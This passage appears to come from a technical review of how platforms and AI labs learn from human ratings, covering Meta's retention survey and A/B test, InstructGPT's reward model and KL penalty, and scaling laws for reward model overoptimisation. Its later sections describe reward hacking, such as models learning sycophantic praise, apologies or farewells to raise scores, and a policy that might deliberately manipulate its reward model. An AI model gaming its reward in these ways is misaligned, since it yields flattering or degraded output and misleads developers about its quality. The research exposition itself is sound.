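| Retentive Relevance | how likely the user is to return to the platform "to view more posts like this" | 63,708 |
| Interest Matching | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 58,872 |
| Worth Your Time | "Was this video worth your time?" | 76,263 |

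Meta collected the answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025 and put each question to a separate sample of users. The survey appeared straight after a video, whether the user had watched or skipped it. Kuaishou's panel, which appears only after some viewing, misses people who dislike a video enough to leave immediately.

To correct for nonresponse, the researchers estimated each user's probability of answering from their age group, region, time on the platform and level of activity, and weighted the answers accordingly. After weighting, the groups differed little on these characteristics. The method cannot correct for differences that Meta does not measure. If two users match on these characteristics but the bored one ignores the survey, the weighted answers will still overstate users' interest.

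The researchers then tested how much each question helped predict whether a user would come back the next day. Their baseline model's inputs included 28 days of past engagement, the same day's activity, what the user had done with the video, and demographic details. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen user who returned than to one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

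| Inputs to the model | AUC, all users | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no survey | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Baseline and Retentive Relevance | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Baseline and Worth Your Time | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Baseline and Interest Matching | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Only Retentive Relevance made a statistically significant difference. It also raised accuracy across all users from 78% to 83%. The gain in AUC was larger for people with little history, whom the platform otherwise knows least about. For them, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

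People who say they will come back tend to do so, but their answers may not reveal anything about the video. Someone who opens the app every morning could truthfully answer "very likely" after almost any video. The baseline model can detect that habit from the logs, but the logs do not show that a person has an exam or a long flight tomorrow, or plans to delete the app. Answers that reflect this knowledge would improve the forecast even if the video had no effect on whether the person returned.

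*Baseline and Incremental* makes a related distinction in Instagram engagement predictions, between what a viewer would do anyway and the extra engagement due to a particular item. Both can help forecast who will return, but a ranking system needs to predict the extra engagement to choose between two videos for the same person.

The UTIS survey question is the same as Interest Matching, which did not significantly improve the forecast of next-day return. Yet Meta says that ranking by predicted answers to it increased retention on Reels. If both findings are right, a question can fail to predict who returns and still help a platform choose videos that bring people back. A question could also predict who returns without helping to choose such videos, so only a live test can show whether Retentive Relevance is useful for ranking.

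### The predictor and its thresholds

Before running that test, the researchers built a logistic regression model to predict the missing survey answers. The model multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability *p* with the logistic function σ. The inputs include predicted engagement, details of the content, the user's past interactions and signs of negative feedback. Answers of "likely" and "very likely" count as 1, and "unlikely" and "very unlikely" count as 0. The researchers trained the model with the logistic loss for single ratings, plus a penalty that discourages large weights.

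The researchers left out neutral answers because including them made the model worse at separating positive answers from negative ones. As a result, *p* estimates the share of positive answers among only the non-neutral ones. Suppose 100 people answer about similar videos, and 40 are positive, 40 neutral and 20 negative. The model is trained on 60 of these answers, so its target probability is 40/60, or 67%, although only 40% of the people said they were likely to return. YouTube and Google instead grouped three-star ratings with the bad ones, so neutral answers like these would have lowered their estimates.

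This predictor is in some tension with the case for the survey. The researchers found that each engagement signal carried little information about the survey answers, and took this as evidence that the survey measures something new. But their predictor has to estimate those answers largely from current and past engagement. It can combine many weak signals, but *p* will still mostly miss whatever behaviour does not reveal about someone's intentions.

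The ranking system adds two adjustments to each video's existing score:

final score = base score + boost + demotion

boost = α if *p* > 0.76, otherwise 0

demotion = −β · (0.38 − *p*) if *p* < 0.38, otherwise 0

Here α is a positive number and β lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers do not publish the values they used. They set the upper threshold so that 80% of the predictions above it were correct, but accepted 60% for predictions below the lower one. Neutral answers aside, about two in five demotions are therefore of videos the user would have rated positively. Videos between the thresholds keep their original scores because their predictions are too uncertain.

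Suppose α is 0.05 and β is 0.5, and the system has three videos to rank for one user:

| Video | Base score | *p* | Adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank | 0.74 | 0.20 | −0.09 | 0.65 |
| Football highlights | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Bread-making | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.75 |

The prank video drops from first to last because it loses half of 0.38 − 0.20, or 0.09. The bread-making video moves from last to first. With a base score of 0.90, the prank video would have ended at 0.81 and stayed on top. The largest possible demotion with these values is 0.19, so a sufficiently engaging video can stay on top however low its predicted survey answer is. Google's hinge was harsher and would have given such a video no reward.

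The boost also applies all at once, while the demotion grows gradually as *p* falls. A video whose *p* rises from 0.75 to 0.77 gains the full 0.05, but one whose *p* falls from 0.39 to 0.37 loses only 0.005. Gradual demotion makes sense because the negative predictions are often wrong, and it takes very little from the doubtful cases near the threshold.

The fixed thresholds affect users differently. If a user is so enthusiastic that every candidate video has a *p* above 0.76, all the videos receive the same boost and their order does not change. If a user's predictions all fall below 0.38, every video loses points, but those with the lowest *p* lose the most, so the order can still change.

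### The 14-day test

The researchers tested the adjusted ranking against the ordinary one in an A/B test lasting 14 days. They report these changes with 95% confidence intervals:

| Measure | Change (%) | Interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | 0.004 to 0.056 |
| Communication between users | +0.052 | 0.013 to 0.091 |
| How often users liked videos | +0.169 | 0.069 to 0.269 |
| How often users skipped videos | −0.188 | −0.273 to −0.103 |
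| Content that users reported | −1.36 | −1.47 to −1.25 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527 | −1.622 to −1.432 |
| Taps on "not interested" | −2.6 | −3.9 to −1.3 |
| Reports relative to likes | −0.825 | −0.900 to −0.750 |

The researchers chose the survey question for its link with retention, but the effect on retention is the smallest in the table. An increase of 0.030% means three extra sessions for every 10,000. On a platform with a billion sessions a day, that would be 300,000 more, which is why companies run experiments large enough to detect such changes. However, the margin of error is ±0.026, so the interval barely excludes zero. The table contains only statistically significant results, and if the researchers tracked many other measures, one of them could easily have reached significance by chance.

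The fall in complaints is much better established. People reported less content and said "not interested" less often. But this check is less independent than the dismissals in Google's test, because Meta's predictor uses negative feedback as an input. The predictor may have reduced complaints partly by finding videos that attract them, which a platform could do without a survey. A third group of users, with videos demoted on predicted negative feedback alone, would have separated this effect from the survey's.

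The test also did not compare the three questions. Retentive Relevance was the best predictor of return in the offline data, but the researchers report no live results for the other two questions under the same conditions, so an adjustment based on "worth your time" might have raised sessions by just as much.

### Letting retention choose the question

Platforms turned to surveys to learn what they couldn't from engagement, so choosing the question by how well it predicts behaviour partly defeats the purpose. Someone might watch short videos for an hour each night, regret it, and come back the next night. If asked whether a video was worth their time, they may truthfully answer "not at all". But that answer does not help predict their return, so a question that attracted many such answers would do badly in the researchers' comparison. A question can do badly there because it is poorly designed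 or because it measures something that does not drive return visits.

Retentive Relevance still overlaps with the other questions. When the researchers averaged users' answers within each type of content, its correlation was 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest matching. It was closer to "worth your time" for learning or do-it-yourself videos, and closer to interest matching for celebrities and fashion. Unlike a count of visits, the question lets users say that they do not want to come back for more of something. A practical argument for using it is that a company is more likely to keep a survey signal in its ranking formula if the signal helps retention than if it reduces visits.

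Meta was not the first to choose a question by its results. Cunningham and colleagues describe platforms that tried different wordings until the answers correlated with their existing measures of content quality. Former Facebook employees said the company picked "good for the world" because it tracked other measures of misinformation. In those cases the platform used a survey to support a judgement about quality. With Retentive Relevance, the standard is whether people come back, which is a business goal and not the same as whether the product is good for them. The researchers mention the risk of optimising for retention at the expense of well-being in their ethics checklist.

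The researchers became more careful about long-term claims between versions. In the preprint, Bakhshi and colleagues (2025) wrote that their question captured "longer term user intentions" and that such feedback could help align AI systems with users' long-term interests. In the 2026 version, they refer instead to next-day retention and "stated interests", and they add that one-day forecasts and a 14-day experiment "do not by themselves establish longer-run user value effects".

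Two weeks may be too short even to establish the effect on retention. Cunningham and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

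## OpenAI's reward models trained on hired raters

YouTube, Google and Meta trained their satisfaction predictors on users' ratings of something the platform had just shown them, while OpenAI trained its reward models on judgements from hired contractors. The contractors compared several answers to a request that usually came from someone else. The method developed over four papers between 2017 and 2022, and much of the work went into getting reliable judgements from the contractors.

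### From robots to summaries

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, collected 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Robots trained on these comparisons did nearly as well as robots trained on the tasks' true scores, but results on the games were mixed. The contractors who made the comparisons had only a one- or two-sentence description of each task, but its wording could affect the results. For a four-legged robot, the researchers asked them to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright". The robot then did better than it did with simulated feedback based on the true score, apparently because staying upright was a useful intermediate goal.

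The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the reward model learned only from early, clumsy behaviour and became unreliable as the policy changed. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the same rally repeated endlessly. The researchers therefore kept collecting comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour. Platforms get this benefit automatically because their surveys cover what the recommender currently shows.

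*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Raters from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, picked the best of four outputs. About 5,000 of these choices were enough to teach the model to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its writing to the original model's at least 86% of the time.

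Summarisation went less well. After training on 60,000 rater choices, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and some raters seem to have treated copied sentences as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people. The models had learned to produce what the raters liked, but the raters' criteria differed from the researchers'. The researchers agreed with the raters on the best summary only 46% of the time, compared with about 60% agreement among themselves and 25% expected by chance.

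In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues responded by supervising the raters more closely. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave raters regular feedback. When choosing between two summaries of a Reddit post, raters now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons and took raters thousands of hours.

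People preferred summaries from the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), to those by the posts' own writers 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the benefit of human feedback came from the trained models writing longer summaries. The reward model also favoured length more than people did. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues also found that optimising too strongly for an early reward model's score made the summaries worse.

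### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask. The researchers started from GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Most of the prompts for the reward model came from customers trying earlier versions of InstructGPT on a test page.

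OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. Candidates took a screening test with four parts:

- flagging sensitive text, such as toxic or political material, which the researchers compared with their own labels
- ranking several responses to a prompt, again compared with the researchers' choices
- writing answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from one to seven
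- saying which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two parts and an average grade of six on the third, but used their own judgement to make the final choice.

The contractors' work went into the first two of three training stages:

| Stage | Training prompts | From customers | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
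| Imitating example answers | 12,725 | 1,430 | a written answer |
| Training the reward model | 33,207 | 26,584 | a ranking of four to nine responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 31,144 | nothing |

In the last stage the policy wrote about 256,000 responses, roughly eight for each prompt, and the reward model scored them all.

Ranking saves effort because the rater reads the prompt and each response only once but produces many comparisons. If a rater ranks four responses in the order A, B, C, D, then A beats the other three, B beats C and D, and C beats D, for a total of six pairs. Ranking *K* responses gives *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, or 36 for nine responses. Raters could also declare ties, and the researchers discarded those pairs. Ouyang and colleagues don't give the total number of pairs, but say it was about ten times the number of prompts. At 6 to 36 pairs each, 33,207 prompts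 would yield about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before removing ties.

These pairs contain less information than the same number of separate comparisons, because each response appears in several of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model began to memorise its training data within a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging the Bradley-Terry loss over them:

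L = −[ 2 / (*K*(*K* − 1)) ] · Σ log σ( *r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻) )

The sum runs over every pair of responses to the prompt. Dividing by the number of pairs stops a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

The reward model had 6 billion parameters. The researchers found that training one with 175 billion could be unstable, and it would have needed far more computing power. They used the smaller reward model for every version of InstructGPT, including the largest, which had 29 times as many parameters.

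Raters agreed with each other about which response was better 72.6% of the time. In a test that divided the raters into five groups, reward models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other raters with 69.6% accuracy. A reward model was therefore almost as good as another rater at predicting a rater's choice. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons. A single label can't show whether a choice was obvious or whether half the raters would have chosen the other response.

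Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt with examples of good answers. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to GPT-3 with 175 billion. A policy trained to please certain raters should do well with those raters, so the researchers also hired people who had contributed no training data. These new raters preferred InstructGPT about as often, but they came from the same two suppliers as the first group. When the answer was supposed to come only from a text in the prompt, InstructGPT made up facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

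### The KL penalty and the pretraining term

In the last stage, training adjusts the policy π to maximise

E[ *r*(*x*, *y*) − β · log( π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*) ) ] + γ · E[ log π(*t*) ]

where E denotes an average. The first average is over customers' prompts *x* and the policy's own responses *y*. The second is over passages *t* from the text that GPT-3 originally learned from. π₀ is the model at the start of this stage, after it has learned to imitate the example answers. The constants β and γ set the strength of the second and third terms, and OpenAI used 0.02 and 27.8.

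The first term, the reward model's score, trains the policy to write responses that raters would probably prefer. On its own, it would also reward text that the reward model scored too highly.

The second term, the KL penalty, is based on the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of writing a response and the starting model's. If training has not changed the probability, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and there is no penalty. The more training has raised the probability, the larger the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

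According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model learned from, where its scores are more reliable, and discourages the policy from giving the same kind of answer every time. Ziegler and colleagues relied on it to keep story continuations coherent and on topic, because their raters judged only style.

Suppose a user asks for comments on a poem, and the reward model overvalues praise. Midway through training, the policy might write either of two 50-token responses. One gives specific advice, and the policy is only slightly more likely to write it than the starting model was. The other is lavish praise, and training has made each of its tokens about 1.65 times as likely on average. The natural logarithm of 1.65 is about 0.5, so the log ratio over 50 tokens is about 25.

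| Response | Score | Log ratio | Penalty | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific advice | 2.0 | 2 | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| Lavish praise | 2.3 | 25 | 0.50 | 1.80 |

The praise scores higher before the penalty, but the advice scores higher after it. If β were 0.01, the penalties would be half as large and the praise would score higher, 2.05 to 1.98.

The same arithmetic shows how far the penalty can hold the policy back. Leaving aside the third term, the best possible policy gives every response to a prompt the same score after the penalty. Otherwise it could gain by shifting probability from one response to another. Setting *r* − β · log(π/π₀) equal to a constant and solving for π gives

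π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) · e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)

The praise leads by 0.3, and 0.3 divided by 0.02 is 15, so full training would multiply the odds of praise over advice by e^15, or about 3.3 million. If the starting model was reasonably likely to write the praise, the trained policy will write it almost every time. A penalty this weak therefore prevents gibberish much better than it prevents fluent responses that the reward model overrates.

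The third term keeps the model from losing other skills. Without it, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including answering questions about a passage and translating French into English. The researchers fixed most of this by also rewarding the model for predicting ordinary text well. They tried a stronger KL penalty instead, but even with β at 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, the model did not fully recover on the two tests they tracked, and its reward fell sharply. The recovery was probably incomplete because the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect skills those prompts seldom require.

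### How hired ratings differ from a product survey

OpenAI told its raters what to look for, whereas viewers who answer a satisfaction survey decide for themselves what "satisfied" means. While collecting the training data, the researchers told raters to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluations, they defined helpful, truthful and harmless responses and explained what to do when these aims conflicted. The reward model therefore learned a different priority from the one used to judge the result. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the model on their own preferences as well as the raters'. They also suspect that InstructGPT hedges too much on simple questions partly because they encouraged raters to reward responses that expressed uncertainty.

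Because its standards were written down, OpenAI could measure whether raters agreed with its researchers and correct them when they didn't. YouTube has no comparable way to correct a viewer's report of enjoying a video. Paying people to complete assigned tasks also avoids most of the nonresponse bias that affects surveys, but 40 contractors may not represent users well.

The comparisons are also easier to arrange for a language model, because it can generate nine responses to the same prompt and a rater can read them all in one sitting. A platform surveys a viewer about the one video they have just seen, and nobody knows how they would have felt about a different video at that moment. Survey answers therefore still reflect the viewer's mood and strictness, which largely cancel out in comparisons.

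A drawback of using hired raters is that the person judging a response is not the person who asked for it. Someone who requests a resignation letter knows whether they want to stay on good terms with their employer, but the rater has only the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues warn that raters may misread what the user wanted, and they told raters to skip prompts that were too unclear. The rater also doesn't send the letter and see how the employer reacts. But a rater may be less swayed than a poem's author by a response that praises the poem.

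InstructGPT's reward model receives no information about the user beyond the prompt, so it gives a response the same score for everyone who types the same prompt. YouTube's classifier of borderline videos likewise gives a video the same score for every viewer.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Reward models trained on human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. For mathematics and programming, developers can often check an answer automatically by comparing it with a known solution or running the code against tests. *PaperGym* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with such checks as the dominant way to improve a language model's reasoning after its initial training. Automatic checks avoid the errors of a learned reward model, but they cover only what the developer can specify. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that developers may also care about style or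 length, and they still have to decide how much each should count.

Many requests have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers increasingly use rubrics, lists of criteria that another AI model applies to each response. A rubric for an apology to a neighbour about a noisy party might give two points for admitting the noise, two for offering to make amends and one for staying under 150 words. A short apology that admits the noise but doesn't offer to make amends would score three out of five. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines such judgements with checks by code, which could count the words in this example. It notes that reward models trained on preferences apply to a wide range of tasks but can be opaque. With a rubric, a developer can at least see which criteria a response lost points on.

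The Chinese company DeepSeek has gone further and dropped the older kind of reward model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its V4 models, the company uses rules and test cases to score tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, it uses a "generative reward model", a language model that reasons about a response under a rubric before scoring it. The model being trained does this scoring itself, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, because the model can apply its own reasoning to new cases. However, the model may overlook the same mistake when judging as it did when writing. Google avoided a similar problem by measuring satisfaction with a different model from the one in the reward.

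DeepSeek also uses these rewards indirectly. It first trains more than ten specialist models, in areas such as mathematics and coding, and then trains a single model to match their output probabilities on text that the single model writes. This second step also minimises a KL divergence, but it moves the model towards the specialists instead of keeping it near its starting point.

Researchers can also train the judge without new human ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading AI models score each sample response against a rubric, and the researchers train a smaller judge to reproduce the median score for each criterion. Using several models reduces the effect of any one model's errors, but it can't remove errors they share. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a weak judge is also vulnerable to reward hacking.

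Rubrics replace OpenAI's instructions to raters as the written description of what a good response should do. When an AI judge applies the rubric, no person has to read the response, so the method is less like a satisfaction survey than InstructGPT was.

Anthropic still uses hired raters. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists "preference selection" among the ways paid crowd workers help improve its models. According to the card, the later stages of training aim to produce an assistant that follows the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model also includes "preference data used during reinforcement learning". Such data could train a reward model like InstructGPT's or an AI judge, but neither document specifies how Anthropic uses it. OpenAI's system card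 for GPT-6 Astra is no more specific. It attributes better alignment partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", which could mean a reward model, a rubric, a program or some mixture of them.

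## What happens when a reward model is optimised too hard

An early GPT model learned to steer every text towards a wedding party because its reward model gave unusually high scores to descriptions of such parties (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026). *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a newer reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

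Both reward models had learned to reward a feature that people like in the right place, and training a language model hard enough against either one makes that feature appear everywhere. Overoptimisation begins when further training still raises the reward model's score but makes the responses worse. Stiennon and colleagues observed this in summaries in 2020. Measuring it in detail was expensive because each amount of training tested needed many new human judgements.

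### A model in place of the raters

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by replacing the people with a model. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels and kept the rest for testing. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The policy had no access to the gold scores, just as an ordinary policy can't see what people really think.

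They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and by best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the language model's weights. The model writes *n* responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger *n* means stronger optimisation.

### How far best-of-n moves the output

For best-of-n, the KL divergence between the selected responses and the model's ordinary ones has a simple formula. Rank all the responses the model might write by their scores, and let *u* be the position of a response in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary response is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of *n* falls near *u* with a probability that is *n* · *u*^(*n*−1) times as high. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the selected responses gives

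KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For *n* = 4 this is 1.39 − 0.75, or about 0.64. For *n* = 1,000 it is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9. The second setting uses 250 times as many responses but moves the output only about nine times as far, because the distance grows with the logarithm of *n*.

The formula assumes that the model hardly ever writes the same response twice. In *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that it is in general only an upper limit. If a model answers only "yes" or "no", with equal probability, the true distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large *n* is. They also showed that the reward model scores the selected response above an ordinary one at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time. That limit is 80% for *n* = 4 and 99.9% for *n* = 1,000, so most of the possible gain in win rate comes at small *n*.

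### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and found that two formulas fitted the results well:

best-of-n: R = *d* · (α − β · *d*)

reinforcement learning: R = *d* · (α − β · log *d*)

Here α describes how fast the gold score climbs at first, and β how strongly it bends back down. Both constants depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve is a parabola with its peak at *d* = α/(2β). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.3 for β, it gives:

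| *n* | KL | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

In this example, the best of 1,000 responses is hardly better than the best of four, and the best of 60,000 is barely better than a random response, even though the proxy's score rises all the way down the table. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it at *n* = 60,000. It predicted the new results well, so it does more than fit the data used to choose it.

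The reinforcement learning curve bends more slowly, since log *d* grows more slowly than *d*. The curve can't be right very close to *d* = 0, where its slope would be infinite. Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. A policy can change its wording in many ways that affect neither score, and all of them add to the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how strongly two methods optimise. The two methods looked more alike when compared by how far the proxy's score had risen, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold score at its peak.

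### Data, size and the KL penalty

More data helped only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many improved results substantially. Larger reward models trained on the same data also gave higher gold scores, and β fell smoothly as they grew.

The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both scores peaked at almost the same distance. The researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner. They tried only these two sizes, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a review of the evidence, still lists the result as weak dependence across two sizes.

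The KL penalty raised the proxy's score at a given distance from the starting model but didn't measurably raise the gold score. In effect, it only stopped training earlier, which a developer can do without a penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the reward model is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. When we select for a high score, half of the gain in score is then, on average, a gain in true quality. The policy does worse than its score suggests, but it still improves as the score rises.

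Response quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better among the training examples, the reward model may have learned that longer is always better. Optimisation then produces longer and longer answers, until the extra words make them worse. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to errors of this kind. A reward model can therefore predict raters' choices well on a held-out sample and still fail as a training target, because the sample contains few of the responses that training will produce.

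Their experiment covers only the gap between a proxy and its source of labels, not the gap between raters' choices and what they really want. Real raters may disagree with a reward model in ways that another reward model does not. All the policies were versions of GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models. The researchers expected that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model might not follow their curves.

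### What later research has changed

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and worked out the effect of data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to reduce to a formula. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then selected from up to 8,192 responses per prompt. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence the policy may use, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

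√( min( log *M*, *K* ) )

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Further optimisation is useless or harmful once *K* exceeds what the data can support, and more data is useless if the policy barely moves. Ten times as many comparisons add only log 10, or 2.3, to the useful distance. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log *M*) by just 40%.

The formula fitted the peak gold scores closely, though for the smallest proxy a plain log *M* fitted almost as well. The strongly diminishing return is better established than the square-root form. Aouad and colleagues also used labels from a model instead of people, and they selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy. Neither study therefore shows where the peak lies for a product trained on human ratings.

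The gold score does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. This proxy scores every response wrongly but ranks them all correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, the true score of best-of-n either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They compare the usual rise and fall to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who overestimated the item most.

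The result also depends on how extreme the reward model's errors can be. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if very large errors are common enough, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the model it started from. The reward models they tested did not appear to have such errors, but they warn that future sources of reward might.

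Several remedies reduce the damage:

- **Collecting new ratings.** Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained the reward model over four rounds, each time adding judgements of the latest policy's responses. Keeping the data from all rounds worked far better than using only the newest. Overoptimisation shrank but did not disappear, and most of the benefit came in the first three rounds. The judgements came from a gold model, and the policy had only 410 million parameters.
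- **Penalising unfamiliar responses.** *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers a response's score if it looks unlike typical ones. In its tests, ordinary best-of-n got worse beyond a certain *n*, while the cautious version kept improving.
- **Choosing less greedily.** Khalaf and colleagues pick among the *n* responses at random, with better odds for higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried this on models that control robots, choosing among 75 candidate actions, and found only a modest benefit.

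*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the pattern remains "remarkably consistent" across training methods and model sizes. It adds that AI judges, which some developers use in place of reward models, are not necessarily harder to exploit when they reason better.

### Ranking as a kind of best-of-n

A recommender that scores a set of videos and shows the viewer the top one looks a lot like best-of-n sampling. The arithmetic carries over exactly if five conditions hold:

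- The candidates are independent random draws from a fixed distribution of items for that viewer.
- The ranker sorts by the satisfaction predictor alone.
- It shows only the top item.
- The same item rarely appears twice among the candidates.
- The supply of items does not change in response to the ranking.

Real feeds break all of these assumptions, some in ways that weaken the optimisation and some in ways that strengthen it. Most platforms combine predicted satisfaction with many other terms, and Meta caps the boost for a high predicted survey answer, so the predictor has much less than full control over the ranking. Showing many items also reduces the divergence at each position. If a platform always picks the best of 1,000 equally likely videos, the KL divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9. If it shows the top ten in random order, the divergence at each position is log 100, or 4.6.

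Picking from existing items can still be strong optimisation once candidate generation is included. The thousand videos that reach the ranker have already been selected from perhaps a billion. If that earlier stage used the same predictor as the ranker, as Meta partly does by training retrieval models on survey predictions, the two stages together would approach a search of the whole catalogue. The maximum KL distance for a choice among a billion equally likely items is log 1,000,000,000, or 20.7, about twice that of best-of-60,000.

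*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if a measure's errors have a thick-tailed distribution and its correlation with the goal is 0.9, selecting anything narrower than the top 49% may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The problem is far milder with normally distributed errors. One platform reported a correlation of only 0.2 for its survey predictions, but much of the gap probably reflects moods and chance taps that no model could predict. A satisfaction predictor also outputs a probability, which cannot exceed 1, so no video can be ranked first because of an extremely large score.

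The more important difference is which outputs the optimiser can reach. A recommender can only pick from its existing catalogue. Best-of-n sampling from a language model is similarly limited, because it can make a response at most *n* times as likely as before. With *n* = 1,000, a response the model would write once in a billion attempts appears at most once in a million.

Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because it changes the probability of every token and the changes multiply. If training doubles the probability of each token in a 500-token response, the whole response becomes 2^500 times as likely. Text that the original model would never have produced can become the trained model's usual answer, and raters may never have judged anything like it. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that Meta's assistant said "bye" more often after it was trained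 to earn heart reactions. A ranker given the same flawed reward could only have promoted farewells already in its catalogue.

### Creators extend the ranker's reach

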